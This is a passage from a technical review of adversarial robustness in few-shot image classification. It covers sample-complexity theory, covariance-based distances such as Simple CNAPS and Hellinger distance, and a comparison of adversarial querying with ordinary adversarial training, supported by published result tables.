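| 1 | 4.07 | 12,200 | 2,550 | above 99.9% | 19% |
| 2 | 2.93 | 8,800 | 1,840 | above 99.9% | 74% |
| 3 | 2.44 | 7,300 | 1,530 | above 99.9% | 96% |
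| 5 | 1.96 | 5,900 | 1,220 | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |
| Exact mean | 1.00 | 3,000 | 500 | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |

Clean accuracy hardly changes while robust accuracy rises from 19% to nearly perfect, as the hypothesis predicts. The noise in w does little harm on a clean query because it is unrelated to the query's own noise, so the products of the two mostly cancel across 10,000 coordinates. An attacker who knows w can align the perturbation with the noise in every coordinate, so that the products add up instead of canceling.

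The same calculation explains the √d. When noise dominates, the average size of a coordinate of w is about 0.8σ/√n. The attack overwhelms the signal if ε times this exceeds 1, so n must exceed about 0.64ε²σ². The dimension enters only through σ, because a one-example classifier can tolerate more noise on clean inputs when there are more coordinates. Schmidt and colleagues let σ² grow in proportion to √d, which is about as fast as it can grow while one example remains enough for clean accuracy. The number of examples needed for robustness therefore also grows as √d. With σ fixed at 5, adding more dimensions would not increase it.

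The table covers only plain averaging. With these values of d, σ and ε, the lower bound for all algorithms is too weak to rule out a better method. For example, a learner that assumed all coordinates of the mean were equal could average the 10,000 coordinates of a single example. This would reduce the error in each coordinate of the estimated mean from about 5 to 0.05 and raise robust accuracy above 99.9%.

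### Does the theorem apply to few-shot classifiers?

Li and colleagues cite this theorem to support their claim that few-shot models could be more vulnerable. But the theorem applies to a learner trained only on the labelled examples, whereas a few-shot classifier also uses an encoder trained on far more base-class images (38,400 on miniImageNet).

Schmidt and colleagues point out that their lower bound may not hold for an algorithm with prior information about θ. The bound applies to algorithms that work for most possible values of θ, but a real algorithm needs to work only for the kinds of classes that occur in practice. Training an encoder is meant to provide information about those classes.

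For example, suppose that training on other classes had identified a 100-dimensional subspace, out of the full 10,000 dimensions, that contains every class mean. An encoder that projected each input onto this subspace would remove 99% of the noise variance. If the subspace involves all coordinates about equally, the noise in each coordinate of w would fall from 5 to 0.5 with a single example. The attack would then lower the score by about 3,030 points, hardly more than with the exact mean, and one-shot robust accuracy would be above 99.9%.

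Schmidt and colleagues also give an example in which a fixed processing step removes the problem. In their second model, every coordinate of an input is either +1 or −1, as in a black-and-white image. A linear classifier again needs many more examples for robustness than for clean accuracy. But if the classifier first rounds each coordinate to the nearer value, it undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, and a single example is enough. In their experiments, a similar thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of training images needed for robustness on handwritten digits. It made no significant difference on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, where no such simple rule recovers the original pixels.

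*Adversarial Training Helps Transfer Learning via Better Representations* (2021) analyses a setting closer to few-shot learning, in which a learner extracts shared linear features from many source tasks and reuses them on a new one. It proves that adversarial training on the source tasks can improve the features and lower the excess risk (the loss above the best achievable) on the new task. Adversarial training helps by focusing more sharply on the source tasks that are easiest to classify. Real encoders are far from linear, but the result shows that how an encoder is trained can improve performance on a new task with little data.

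Passing the data through a feature map does not by itself remove the gap, though. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data*, extend the theorem to nonlinearly transformed data, with a classifier that is linear in nonlinear features. The gap is still of order √d, up to a logarithmic factor. Their lower bound draws the underlying mean from a broad Gaussian distribution, so the learner has no prior knowledge that narrows down where the mean is. An encoder helps to the extent that its training on base classes gives information about where the means of novel classes will be.

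Unlabelled images can make up for missing labelled examples under some conditions. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) return to the original Gaussian model and show that the additional examples the theorem requires do not need labels. The learner trains a first classifier on a few labelled examples, uses it to label the rest, and then averages the newly labelled examples. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reaches the same conclusion for the same model. A standard few-shot task provides no extra images of the novel classes except the queries, and the attacker may have perturbed those.

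In the model of Deng and colleagues, unlabelled data from another source close the gap if each of its two class means is within about a quarter of the separation between the two classes from the corresponding target mean. They tested the idea with 500,000 images from web searches for the ten CIFAR-10 categories, which were noisier pictures of the same kinds of object. Base classes are different kinds of object, and there is no reason to expect the mean for "pipe organ" to be that close to the mean for "electric guitar". This result therefore does not show that base-class images can stand in for missing support images, and if they help, they do so by improving the encoder.

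The encoder also changes what the attacker can do. In the theorem, the attacker perturbs the same coordinates in which the learner estimates the mean, and so can directly exploit all the noise in w. In a few-shot classifier, the learner averages features but the attacker changes pixels. The effect of the attack is 2ε‖Jᵀ(ca − cb)‖₁, where J is the encoder's Jacobian and ca and cb are the estimated prototypes. Error in the prototypes adds Jᵀ(ea − eb) to the vector inside the norm. This error makes the attack much more effective, as in the theorem, if the encoder's features respond strongly to pixels in the directions of the error, but has little effect on the attack if they respond weakly.

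A sensitive encoder can also make a classifier vulnerable by itself, even when the class means are accurate. In the Gaussian example, the exact mean makes the classifier safe at ε = 0.3. But in the PGD tests by Goldblum and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues, undefended prototype classifiers scored at or near zero, whether their prototypes came from one image per class, five per class or a training set of tens of thousands of images, so more accurate means alone would not make these encoders robust. The scores do not refute the theorem, because a real task might need hundreds of examples per class, and a pixel budget cannot be directly converted into the theorem's ε.

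Some of the experimental evidence that robustness needs more data concerns the encoder rather than the class mean. Schmidt and colleagues trained whole networks on different numbers of images and found that robust accuracy kept improving after clean accuracy had levelled off, most clearly on photographs of house numbers. When trained adversarially on the full CIFAR-10 training set, their network correctly classified almost all training images under attack but only 47% of test images. Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images to the 50,000 labelled ones in CIFAR-10 and reached 62.5% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255, compared with 55.4% for an earlier method without the extra images.

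In a few-shot system, the base-class images correspond to these training sets, and adding four more support images per class would leave them unchanged. Li and colleagues' second argument for extra vulnerability also concerns the encoder. The base classes differ from the novel classes, so robustness learned on the base classes may not carry over to the novel ones.

The theorem suggests a direct measurement. With the encoder fixed, a researcher could compute the smallest perturbation that changes each query's predicted class, first using prototypes from the support set and then using means from all 600 images of each novel class in miniImageNet. If the second perturbation were much larger among queries that both versions classify correctly, error in the means would be a substantial cause of fragility. If the two were similar, most of the fragility would come from the encoder.

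## Error in the estimated spread of a class

A prototypical network uses only the mean of each class. Some classifiers also use the class's spread, which they have to estimate from the same few images. With 1,600 features, a class mean has 1,600 entries, while the covariance matrix that describes the spread has about 1.28 million distinct entries.

### Mahalanobis distance

The squared Mahalanobis distance from a query's features z to a class with mean μ and covariance Σ is

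d(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

With a single feature, the squared Mahalanobis distance is the squared offset from the mean divided by the variance. An offset of 2 counts as 4 if the variance is 1, but only as 1 if the variance is 4. With many features, the inverse of the class's covariance matrix, Σ⁻¹, applies the same scaling along every direction in feature space. If Σ is the identity matrix, the squared Mahalanobis distance equals the squared Euclidean distance. Bateni and colleagues object to Euclidean distance because it treats the features as uncorrelated and equally variable.

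The usual estimate of Σ from K support images z₁, …, z_K with prototype c is

S = [(z₁ − c)(z₁ − c)ᵀ + … + (z_K − c)(z_K − c)ᵀ] / (K − 1)

Each term describes spread along one direction, from the prototype to one support image. The K deviations add up to zero, so the last one is determined by the others and S has rank at most K − 1. Five images therefore show spread in at most four directions, and the estimated variance in the other 1,596 is zero. A single image is its own prototype, so its deviation is zero and it gives no information about spread.

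A matrix with zero variance in some direction has no inverse, so the classifier can't use S directly. S also greatly overestimates the variance in the four remaining directions. If the true variance is 1 in every direction, the total is 1,600. The total variance in S is also 1,600 on average, but all of it is in those four directions, with about 400 in each.

### One underestimated variance

Suppose class a has a true variance of 1 along some feature, but the estimate from the support set is 0.1. If the feature is normally distributed, five images give an estimate this low about 1.8% of the time, and two images about 25% of the time.

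Suppose an attacker pushes a query of class a from an offset of 0.2 to 0.5. The query's squared distance to class a rises from 0.04 to 0.25 with the true variance, and from 0.4 to 2.5 with the estimated variance.

Whether the prediction changes depends on the rival class. If the mean of class b is 2 units from that of a, and the push is towards b, the query's offset from b shrinks from 1.8 to 1.5. The margin, now measured with Mahalanobis distances, depends on the variances the classifier uses:

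| Variance used for a | Variance used for b | Margin before the push | Margin after the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (true) | 1 (true) | 3.20 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 2.84 | −0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 32.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.1 + 1 | 1 + 1 | 1.58 | 0.90 |

In the second row, the underestimate makes an otherwise harmless perturbation cause a misclassification. In the third row, the classifier underestimates the spread of both classes by the same factor, which multiplies every distance by ten but leaves the boundary unchanged. The error therefore matters when it differs between classes or directions, as it nearly always will with five images.

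The last row shows a simple remedy, which is to add 1 to each estimated variance. This reduces the query's final squared distance to class a from 2.5 to about 0.23, and the classifier labels the query correctly.

### The blend in Simple CNAPS

Simple CNAPS, the classifier that Bateni and colleagues propose, builds this remedy into its covariance. For class n it uses

Qₙ = λSₙ + (1 − λ)S_task + βI, with λ = K/(K + 1)

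The matrix Qₙ combines the class's own covariance estimate Sₙ, the covariance S_task of all the support images regardless of class, and the identity matrix I scaled by a constant β. The classifier then compares the distances ½(z − cₙ)ᵀQₙ⁻¹(z − cₙ). Sₙ gets a weight of 1/2 with one example, 2/3 with two and 5/6 with five, while β does not depend on the number of examples K. Bateni and colleagues also tried other ratios and learned weights, but this fixed rule worked best.

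The βI term keeps the variance in every direction at β or above, so Qₙ always has an inverse, and no direction can have more than 1/β times the weight it has in Euclidean distance. This limits how much an attacker can gain from an underestimated variance.

The blend is still a rough substitute for the true covariance. The ResNet18 encoder produces 512 features, but the 25 support images of a five-way five-shot task vary in at most 24 directions. In the other 488 directions, Qₙ is β, so the classifier uses a rescaled Euclidean distance.

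With one example per class, Sₙ is zero and every class gets the same matrix, ½S_task + βI, so the boundaries between classes are flat, as in a prototypical network. S_task comes from five images of five different classes, so it mixes the differences between classes with the spread within them. The distance gives the least weight to the directions in which these images differ most, and some of those directions may be the ones that distinguish the classes.

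Simple CNAPS also leaves out a term that would reduce the effect of the error in the example. A full Gaussian classifier adds the logarithm of the variance to the squared distance, because a narrow distribution is denser near its centre. For class a, this term is ln 0.1 ≈ −2.3, which would lower the score after the push from 2.5 to about 0.2, well below b's 2.25.

Despite the crude estimate, Simple CNAPS was 6.1% more accurate on average than its predecessor, CNAPS, which generated a linear classifier from the class means. Bateni and colleagues were surprised that so few images were enough. They attribute this to training the network through the Mahalanobis distance, which leads it to learn features whose covariance a few images can usefully estimate. The gain is in clean accuracy and is little evidence of how the classifier would perform under attack.

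### How many examples a covariance needs

In *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) measured the harm from estimating a covariance from too few examples. Their task was outlier detection in text, with no attacker. A chatbot had to detect requests that matched none of its predefined intents. They trained a language model, RoBERTa, on five examples per intent and scored each request by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. All classes shared one covariance matrix over 768 features.

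On the ROSTD dataset, the detector's AUROC was 85.0% with a covariance estimated from 60 examples and 98.9% with one estimated from about 30,000. The encoder had trained on only five examples per class in both cases, so its features were good enough and the small covariance sample limited the detector. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples. That is still too few to give a 768-dimensional covariance full rank, so a detector can work well without an invertible estimate.

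A real few-shot system does not have 400 spare examples. Talur and colleagues therefore tried shrinkage, which takes 90% of the estimated covariance and adds 10% of the average variance in every direction. These are the five-shot results:

| Dataset | Examples in the covariance | AUROC, plain estimate | AUROC, shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, three broad classes | 15 | 71.4% | 94.9% |
| SNIPS | 25 | 76.6% | 90.2% |
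| ROSTD | 60 | 85.1% | 94.4% |
| CLINC150 | 750 | 94.3% | 94.8% |

Shrinkage helped most when the covariance was estimated from the fewest examples, and hardly at all when there were 750. Using only each feature's variance and ignoring correlations worked nearly as well, reaching 93.9% on ROSTD. A five-way five-shot image task has 25 support images, which puts it near the top of this table. A plain covariance estimate would therefore probably hurt performance considerably there, even on clean queries, and a term like Simple CNAPS's βI would probably recover much of the loss.

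### The metric and the smallest successful perturbation

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Robust Metric Learning*, worked out how the choice of Mahalanobis distance affects an attacker. They studied ordinary nearest-neighbour classifiers that compare inputs directly, without an encoder. Let M be the matrix in the distance d_M(x, y) = (x − y)ᵀM(x − y), which plays the role of Σ⁻¹. Suppose that x is closer to x⁺, an example of its own class, than to x⁻, an example of a rival class. The shortest perturbation that makes the two equally close has Euclidean length

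r = [d_M(x, x⁻) − d_M(x, x⁺)] / (2‖M(x⁺ − x⁻)‖₂)

The numerator is the margin, and the denominator is the fastest rate at which the margin can fall as x moves. Multiplying M by ten changes both by the same factor, so r stays the same, which agrees with the third row of the table of margins.

With one example per class, the smallest r over all rivals is a certified radius, so no shorter perturbation can change the prediction. With several examples per class, Wang and colleagues prove a lower bound on the length of a perturbation that changes a nearest-neighbour classifier's prediction. For each rival example, they take the largest r over the examples of the query's own class. The smallest of these values is the bound.

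Suppose two classes have one example each, at (0, 0) and (2, 0.5), and the query is at the same point as the first example. If both features have a variance of 1, the Euclidean distance r from the query to the decision boundary is 1.03, half the distance between the examples. If the classifier uses a variance of 0.1 for the second feature, r falls to 0.60, and with 0.01 it falls to 0.29. With these smaller variances, an attacker can cross the boundary mostly by changing the second feature, where the classes are only 0.5 apart. When the second variance is 0.1, adding 1 to both variances raises r to 1.01.

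The formula gives the same radius whether or not the variance of 0.1 is an estimation error. If the second feature really has a variance of 0.1, a classifier with the exact covariance has a radius of 0.60, compared with 1.03 for one that uses Euclidean distance. A direction with little spread helps separate clean queries, but a small perturbation along it also changes the Mahalanobis distance a lot. More support images would correct an estimation error but would not remove this effect.

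Wang and colleagues found the same conflict in experiments with far more data than a few-shot task provides. They computed the exact smallest perturbation for each test image under several learned metrics. NCA and LMNN are standard methods that choose M to improve clean accuracy, while their own method, ARML, chooses M to increase r on the training examples. On the MNIST handwritten digits, the share of test images that the classifier got wrong, or that a perturbation of the given Euclidean length could make it get wrong, was:

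| Metric | No perturbation | Length 0.5 | Length 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 3.3% | 11.2% | 27.4% |
| NCA | 2.5% | 14.0% | 45.2% |
| LMNN | 3.2% | 64.1% | 99.9% |
| ARML | 2.4% | 8.9% | 22.2% |

LMNN matched Euclidean distance on clean images but misclassified nearly all images under perturbations of length 1.0. NCA and LMNN were less robust than Euclidean distance on every dataset except Splice, where Euclidean distance already misclassified 32% of clean inputs. ARML had or tied for the lowest error at every perturbation length on all six datasets, so a Mahalanobis distance is not necessarily fragile.

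The formula for r also applies to a few-shot classifier's features if all classes share one matrix, as they do in one-shot Simple CNAPS. The radius is then a distance in feature space, and the corresponding pixel budget depends on the encoder. A system could learn a shared M from the base classes, which have plenty of images, instead of estimating it from the support set.

### A covariance in the training loss

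Li and colleagues use a covariance in training only. They train DN4 on perturbed queries as well as clean ones, and add a penalty when the perturbation changes a query's features. One version of the penalty, the task-conditioned distribution measure (TCD), is

(μ − μ′)ᵀS⁻¹(μ − μ′) + ‖S^(−1/2)(C − C′)S^(−1/2)‖²

Here μ and C are the mean and covariance of the clean query's local vectors, μ′ and C′ are those of the perturbed query, and S is the covariance of all local vectors in the support set. The first term is the squared Mahalanobis distance between the two means. The second is the sum of the squared differences between the two covariances after rescaling by S.

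On miniImageNet, under FGSM at ε = 0.01, TCD raised five-shot accuracy from 54.97% with plain adversarial training to 60.65%, but raised one-shot accuracy only from 41.01% to 41.73%. Li and colleagues attribute the smaller one-shot gain to the difficulty of estimating the support set's covariance from one sample per class.

This explanation is less certain than it seems, because S pools the local vectors of every support image. A five-way one-shot task has 5 × 441 = 2,205 of these vectors, each with 64 entries, so S has full rank. It could still be a poor estimate, since patches of the same photograph resemble one another and five photographs may not represent their classes well.

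A second penalty in the same paper offers a check. SKL compares the class probabilities the model predicts for the clean and the perturbed query, and uses no covariance. The table gives the gain of each penalty over plain adversarial training, in percentage points, under the same attack:

| Dataset | TCD, five-shot | TCD, one-shot | SKL, five-shot | SKL, one-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet | +5.68 | +0.72 | +7.71 | +1.45 |
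| tieredImageNet | +9.94 | −0.45 | +7.91 | +0.49 |
| CIFAR-100 | +0.41 | +0.51 | +3.12 | +10.72 |

On miniImageNet and tieredImageNet, SKL also loses most of its benefit with one example per class, so covariance error cannot fully explain the loss. If it contributed, TCD should fall further behind SKL in one-shot tasks. It does on tieredImageNet and CIFAR-100, but on miniImageNet the gap narrows from 2.0 points to 0.7. Results vary between training runs, so differences of about one point are weak evidence.

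FGSM is a weak test, but results under PGD showed a similar pattern on miniImageNet. For models trained against PGD, TCD raised accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack from 50.31% to 58.83% in five-shot tasks, and from 37.72% to 39.11% in one-shot tasks.

Even if Li and colleagues are right about the cause, this problem differs from the one in Simple CNAPS. DN4 does not use S at test time, so an error in S can only make the encoder worse, not misplace the boundary between novel classes.

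### Hellinger distance and the claim of robustness at ε = 0.30

*ANROT-HELANet* treats each class as a Gaussian distribution, with a mean and a variance for every feature, and compares distributions p and q by their Hellinger distance H:

H² = 1 − ∫√(p(z)q(z)) dz

H is 0 when the distributions are identical and approaches 1 when they barely overlap. For two Gaussians, the formula scales the difference between the means by the average of the two covariances. If one variance is underestimated at 0.1 and the other is 1, the formula uses their average, 0.55, which could limit the effect of the underestimate much as adding a constant to the variance would.

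The abstract reports resilience to adversarial perturbations up to ε = 0.30. The evidence is a single FGSM experiment on five-way five-shot miniImageNet tasks. Accuracy at ε = 0.30 was 66.0% with adversarial training and 35.6% without it. There are no results for PGD or for one-shot tasks under attack.

It is also unclear what the 0.30 refers to, because the training objective adds the perturbation to the image, while the FGSM formula adds it to feature maps. If ε applied to pixels, 0.30 would be about 77 grey levels, and the version without adversarial training would still be well above chance. By contrast, Li and colleagues' undefended DN4 fell below chance on the same benchmark at less than one grey level. At ε = 0.05, both versions of ANROT-HELANet score 88.1%, exactly the clean accuracy, so these two entries are probably the clean result repeated.

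The Hellinger distance could also make a gradient attack look weaker than it is. When a query is far from every class, its distances to the classes are all close to 1 and hardly change as the query moves. The gradient can then become too small to compute. This is a form of gradient masking, and testing with FGSM alone would not reveal it.

The mathematical argument for the training objective also contains an error. *ANROT-HELANet* starts from a correct statement, log ∫√(pq) dz = log(1 − H²), and then moves the logarithm inside the integral to get ∫ log(pq) dz = 2 log(1 − H²). This step is invalid because the logarithm of an integral does not generally equal the integral of the logarithm. If p and q are the same Gaussian, for example, H is 0 and the right-hand side is 0, but the left-hand side is minus infinity. The bound derived from this step therefore does not follow.

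The Hellinger-based loss may still be useful in practice. Replacing it with one based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, a more common measure of the difference between distributions, lowered clean five-shot accuracy on miniImageNet from 88.1% to 78.3%. But the paper does not compare the two losses under attack. The 30-point difference at ε = 0.30 comes from comparing training with and without perturbed examples, so it is not evidence that the Hellinger distance makes the classifier more robust.

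## Training the encoder against perturbed queries

Undefended few-shot classifiers lose nearly all their accuracy under PGD whichever way they compare images, so most defences modify the encoder. The usual method is adversarial training, which at each step perturbs the images to raise the model's current loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those images. A few-shot system can do this within episodes, or while learning to classify all the base classes at once. Researchers disagree about which gives the more robust encoder.

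### Adversarial querying

Goldblum and colleagues put adversarial training inside episodic training and called the result adversarial querying. Each training step has four parts:

1. Sample a task from the base classes, with a support set and some queries.
2. Adapt the classifier to the clean support images, which for a prototypical network means computing the prototypes.
3. Perturb each query with PGD, within the budget, to raise the loss of the adapted classifier.
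4. Update the encoder's weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed queries. The gradient passes through the prototypes as well as the query features, because the same encoder produces both.

Training minimises E[max L(θ, S, x + δ, y)] over the weights θ. The maximum is over perturbations δ within the budget, and the average is over support sets S and queries x with their labels y.

Unlike the loss on clean queries, the loss on perturbed queries depends on how strongly the encoder reacts to pixel changes. In the earlier 1,000-pixel example, the query had a margin m of 0.80, and an attacker with budget ε could lower it by 50ε. At ε = 8/255 the margin falls to −0.77, and the loss, log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), rises from 0.37 to 1.15. Suppose a weight update halves each pixel's effect on the margin but leaves the features of clean images unchanged. The update lowers the loss under attack from 1.15 to 0.69,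 which improves the adversarial querying objective. It does not improve the ordinary training objective, because the clean loss stays at 0.37.

On five-shot miniImageNet tasks, adversarial querying gave a prototypical network 52.04% clean accuracy and 27.99% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD at ε = 8/255. Without the defence, the figures were 70.23% and 0.00%. On CIFAR-FS, the defended network reached 63.53% clean accuracy and 40.11% robust accuracy.

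Goldblum and colleagues also attacked a defended R2-D2, the classifier that fits a small linear model to the support features. On miniImageNet, its robust accuracy was 31.52% against a single run of PGD and 30.31% against PGD run from 20 random starting points, so the single run had missed few successful attacks. On CIFAR-FS, robust accuracy was higher with 20 starting points (46.57%) than with the single run (44.80%). More restarts cannot make an attack weaker on the same model and queries, so something else must have differed between those two tests.

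Defences that need less computation did much worse than adversarial querying. Two of them clean up each image before passing it to an undefended R2-D2. DefenseGAN replaces the image with the closest one a generative model can produce, and the other removes noise and then sharpens the image. On five-shot CIFAR-FS tasks, they reached 28.05% and 23.00% robust accuracy, respectively, and both cut clean accuracy to 35.15%. With adversarial querying, R2-D2 reached 69.25% clean accuracy and 44.80% robust accuracy.

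The extra training time depends on the classifier. Adversarial querying made each training epoch about 40% longer for the prototypical network and almost five times as long for MetaOptNet, which has to solve a support vector machine problem for every task.

### Why the support images stay clean

Adversarial querying perturbs only the queries because the query loss is a proxy for accuracy at test time. If the attacker will perturb queries but not the support set, training should lower the loss on perturbed queries with a clean support set. Perturbing only the support images would instead train the model to classify clean queries after learning from perturbed examples.

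Perturbing both the support and query images doubles the number of attacks to compute, and the attacks take up most of the training time. Goldblum and colleagues tested whether the extra computation was worthwhile using MAML, which retrains the whole network on the support set. On five-shot miniImageNet, perturbing only the queries gave 33.45% clean and 23.07% robust accuracy. Perturbing the support images as well lowered these to 29.98% and 22.55%.

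On Omniglot, a dataset of handwritten characters, MAML's robust accuracy fell from 95.85% to 77.73% when training perturbed both the support and query images. It recovered to 95.65% when the model also fine-tuned on perturbed support images at test time. MAML had evidently come to depend on perturbed examples. A prototypical network only averages the support features, so it might not respond in the same way.

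### Comparison with ordinary adversarial training

An alternative is to ignore episodes. Goldblum and colleagues trained each encoder as an ordinary classifier of all the base classes, using perturbed images, and then put a few-shot classifier on top. These are their five-shot miniImageNet results:

| Classifier | Clean, ordinary | Clean, querying | PGD, ordinary | PGD, querying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
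| Prototypical network | 31.14% | 52.04% | 22.31% | 27.99% |
| R2-D2 | 39.13% | 57.87% | 25.33% | 31.52% |
| MetaOptNet | 50.23% | 60.71% | 22.45% | 28.08% |

Outside one-shot tasks, adversarial querying gives higher accuracy under attack than ordinary adversarial training in every comparison, but much of its lead comes from higher clean accuracy. Under attack, the prototypical network retained 72% of its clean accuracy with ordinary adversarial training and only 54% with querying. However, the ordinary version's clean accuracy was only 31%, not far above the 20% expected from guessing, so it had much less room to fall. In one-shot tasks, the ordinary version was slightly more accurate under attack, at 18.06% against 17.69%, but both scores are below chance.

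A clean accuracy of 31.14% suggests that the ordinary encoder and the prototypes were a poor match. Ordinary classification trains the encoder under a linear layer, which does nothing to make Euclidean distances between features meaningful. Rescaling the feature vectors, as Hou and Sato did with undefended encoders, might therefore have narrowed the gap with querying.

### How much the classifier on top matters

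R2-D2 had the highest robust accuracy of the three with either kind of training, although MetaOptNet had a more powerful encoder. To find out why, Goldblum and colleagues repeated adversarial querying with R2-D2's encoder architecture under all three classifiers. Robust accuracy in five-shot tasks was:

| Classifier on R2-D2's architecture | miniImageNet | CIFAR-FS |
|---|---|---|
| R2-D2 | 31.52% | 44.80% |
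| Prototypical network | 28.39% | 40.59% |
| MetaOptNet | 24.68% | 41.90% |

R2-D2 stayed ahead, so its lead did not come from its encoder architecture. Without a defence, R2-D2 and MetaOptNet had almost the same clean accuracy on this architecture (73.02% and 73.15% on miniImageNet), so the difference appeared only with adversarial training. Goldblum and colleagues concluded that the lead came from the head, the classifier on top of the encoder. R2-D2's head uses ridge regression, which fits a linear model and penalises large weights.

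The three encoders had the same architecture but different weights, because each was trained with its own head. Ridge regression might be harder to fool at test time, or it might produce a better encoder during training. Swapping the heads on a single trained encoder would separate these two effects.

A related test with MAML shows that a robust encoder should stay fixed at test time. When MAML retrained only its last layer on the support set, five-shot accuracy rose from 33.45% to 40.06% on clean queries and from 23.07% to 25.15% under attack.

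### Episodic adversarial training under FGSM

Li and colleagues use a similar procedure, which they call episode-based adversarial training, but their loss adds up the errors on clean and perturbed queries instead of using only the perturbed ones. They also differ in creating the perturbations with FGSM, choosing a random ε of up to 0.02 for each task. Both choices make the training milder. DN4, the classifier that matches local patches, reached 71.54% clean accuracy with this defence and 70.39% with no defence.

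They applied the method to six designs with the same four-layer encoder. Two of these are new here: CAN uses attention to pick out matching regions of two images, and CovaMNet compares a query's patches with the covariance of a class's patches. The results are for five-shot miniImageNet tasks:

| Design | Clean | FGSM, ε = 0.003 | FGSM, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DN4 | 71.54% | 63.31% | 54.97% |
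| CovaMNet | 64.65% | 57.57% | 43.10% |
| Relation network | 62.45% | 54.94% | 39.86% |
| Prototypical network | 63.70% | 55.68% | 39.05% |
| CAN | 64.64% | 56.04% | 38.83% |
| DeepEMD | 60.20% | 52.65% | 38.35% |

Li and colleagues attribute DN4's lead to the way it pools all the patches of a class and matches each query patch to them separately. Local features alone cannot explain the lead, since CAN and DeepEMD also compare local features and do no better than the prototypical network, which uses one vector per image. Some of the lead could also be an artefact of FGSM, since DN4's nearest-neighbour matching may make its gradients noisy.

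PGD would be a better test, but Li and colleagues report PGD results only for DN4. When trained on FGSM perturbations, DN4 had 71.86% clean accuracy in this experiment and 28.60% accuracy under ten-step PGD with ε = 0.02. Training on PGD perturbations instead lowered clean accuracy to 66.96% and raised accuracy under PGD to 50.31%. Under FGSM at ε = 0.01, the two models performed almost the same, with 58.51% accuracy after FGSM training and 59.86% after PGD training. The ranking of the six designs therefore holds only for a weak attack, and none of the six was trained against a strong one.

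### Are episodes necessary?

Li and colleagues argue that tasks built from novel classes closely resemble those built from base classes, even though the classes differ, because every task requires the model to distinguish a few classes using a few examples. A model that learns to handle attacked tasks should therefore handle new attacked tasks too.

Their evidence compares the two kinds of adversarial training under the same classifier, in five-shot miniImageNet tasks with FGSM at ε = 0.01:

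| Design | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, FGSM | Episodic, clean | Episodic, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DN4 | 52.12% | 38.19% | 71.54% | 54.97% |
| Prototypical network | 54.61% | 36.58% | 63.70% | 39.05% |
| DeepEMD | 55.09% | 37.61% | 60.20% | 38.35% |

Episodes help DN4 substantially. For the other two classifiers, they mostly improve clean accuracy, while robust accuracy rises by only 2.5 and 0.7 points. The prototypical network retains 61% of its clean accuracy with episodes and 67% without them, as in the experiments on adversarial querying.

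Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Few-shot Image Classification*, take the opposite view. They train the encoder on PGD-perturbed images as an ordinary classifier of all the base classes, so each batch can mix many classes instead of five. They then discard the final layer, freeze the encoder, and fit a new classifier to the clean support images.

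They tried two such classifiers. One is a plain linear layer. The other assigns each query to the nearest class average, after shifting the averages towards similar base classes (the "calibrated" columns below). The table compares both with their own runs of adversarial querying, in five-shot miniImageNet tasks under 20-step PGD at ε = 8/255:

| Encoder | Querying, clean | Querying, PGD | Linear, clean | Linear, PGD | Calibrated, clean | Calibrated, PGD |
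|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 59.32% | 32.18% | 61.35% | 30.63% | 61.30% | 33.41% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 57.11% | 33.62% | 62.93% | 30.52% | 63.60% | 36.06% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 62.41% | 33.62% | 72.11% | 32.29% | 70.13% | 35.40% |
| DenseNet121 | 56.65% | 17.77% | 57.45% | 27.89% | 58.59% | 32.24% |
| DenseNet161 | 55.97% | 16.69% | 59.84% | 27.11% | 60.92% | 33.87% |

The linear layer is a fairer test of the encoder than the calibrated averages, which use extra information about the base classes. With the linear layer, ordinary training gives higher clean accuracy than querying on all five encoders. Under attack, it is one to three points less accurate than querying on the first three encoders but about ten points more accurate on the two DenseNets, where querying's accuracy is below chance. Its accuracy under attack is also lower than querying's in five-shot tests on CIFAR-FS,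 tieredImageNet and CUB, a collection of bird photographs, though the gap on CUB is only 0.04 points.

Unlike querying, Subramanya and Pirsiavash's method uses a running average of the encoder's weights instead of the final weights. This is a common way to improve an adversarially trained network and has nothing to do with episodes. With ResNet18, removing the averaging lowered robust accuracy from 30.63% to 27.96% for the linear layer and from 33.41% to 30.42% for the calibrated averages, leaving both below the 32.18% from querying. Although Goldblum and colleagues' baseline did not compete with querying, these results show that ordinary adversarial training can do so. They do not show that episodes are useless.

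With WideResNet-28-10 on four graphics cards, training with querying took about 100 hours (60 epochs of 1.7 hours each), and ordinary training took about 90 hours (250 epochs of 0.36 hours each). A practical advantage is that one encoder works for tasks with any number of classes or examples.

Both sides agree on keeping the support images clean. When Subramanya and Pirsiavash added perturbed support images while fitting the linear layer in one-shot tasks, robust accuracy dropped from 19.56% to about 19%.

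### Improving and combining the two kinds of training

A second group reached much higher numbers with ordinary training. In 2022, Dong, Wang and colleagues, in *Improving Adversarially Robust Few-shot Image Classification with Generalizable Representations*, added three parts to it:

- An extra classifier learns to tell from the features whether an image is clean or perturbed, so the encoder has to keep information about the perturbation.
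- The loss gives more weight to perturbed images that fool the network in few PGD steps or raise its loss a lot.
- A small network, the purifier, learns to turn the features of a perturbed image back into those of the clean one. It stays in place at test time, and the attack in their tests takes it into account.

With a ResNet12 encoder and prototypes at test time, this method reached 64.60% clean accuracy and 50.71% under 20-step PGD on five-shot miniImageNet, at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. Adversarial querying with the same architecture had nearly the same clean accuracy (64.47%) but only 30.80% under attack. Most of that gap came from plain adversarial training, which scored 60.65% clean and 47.41% under attack without the three additions.

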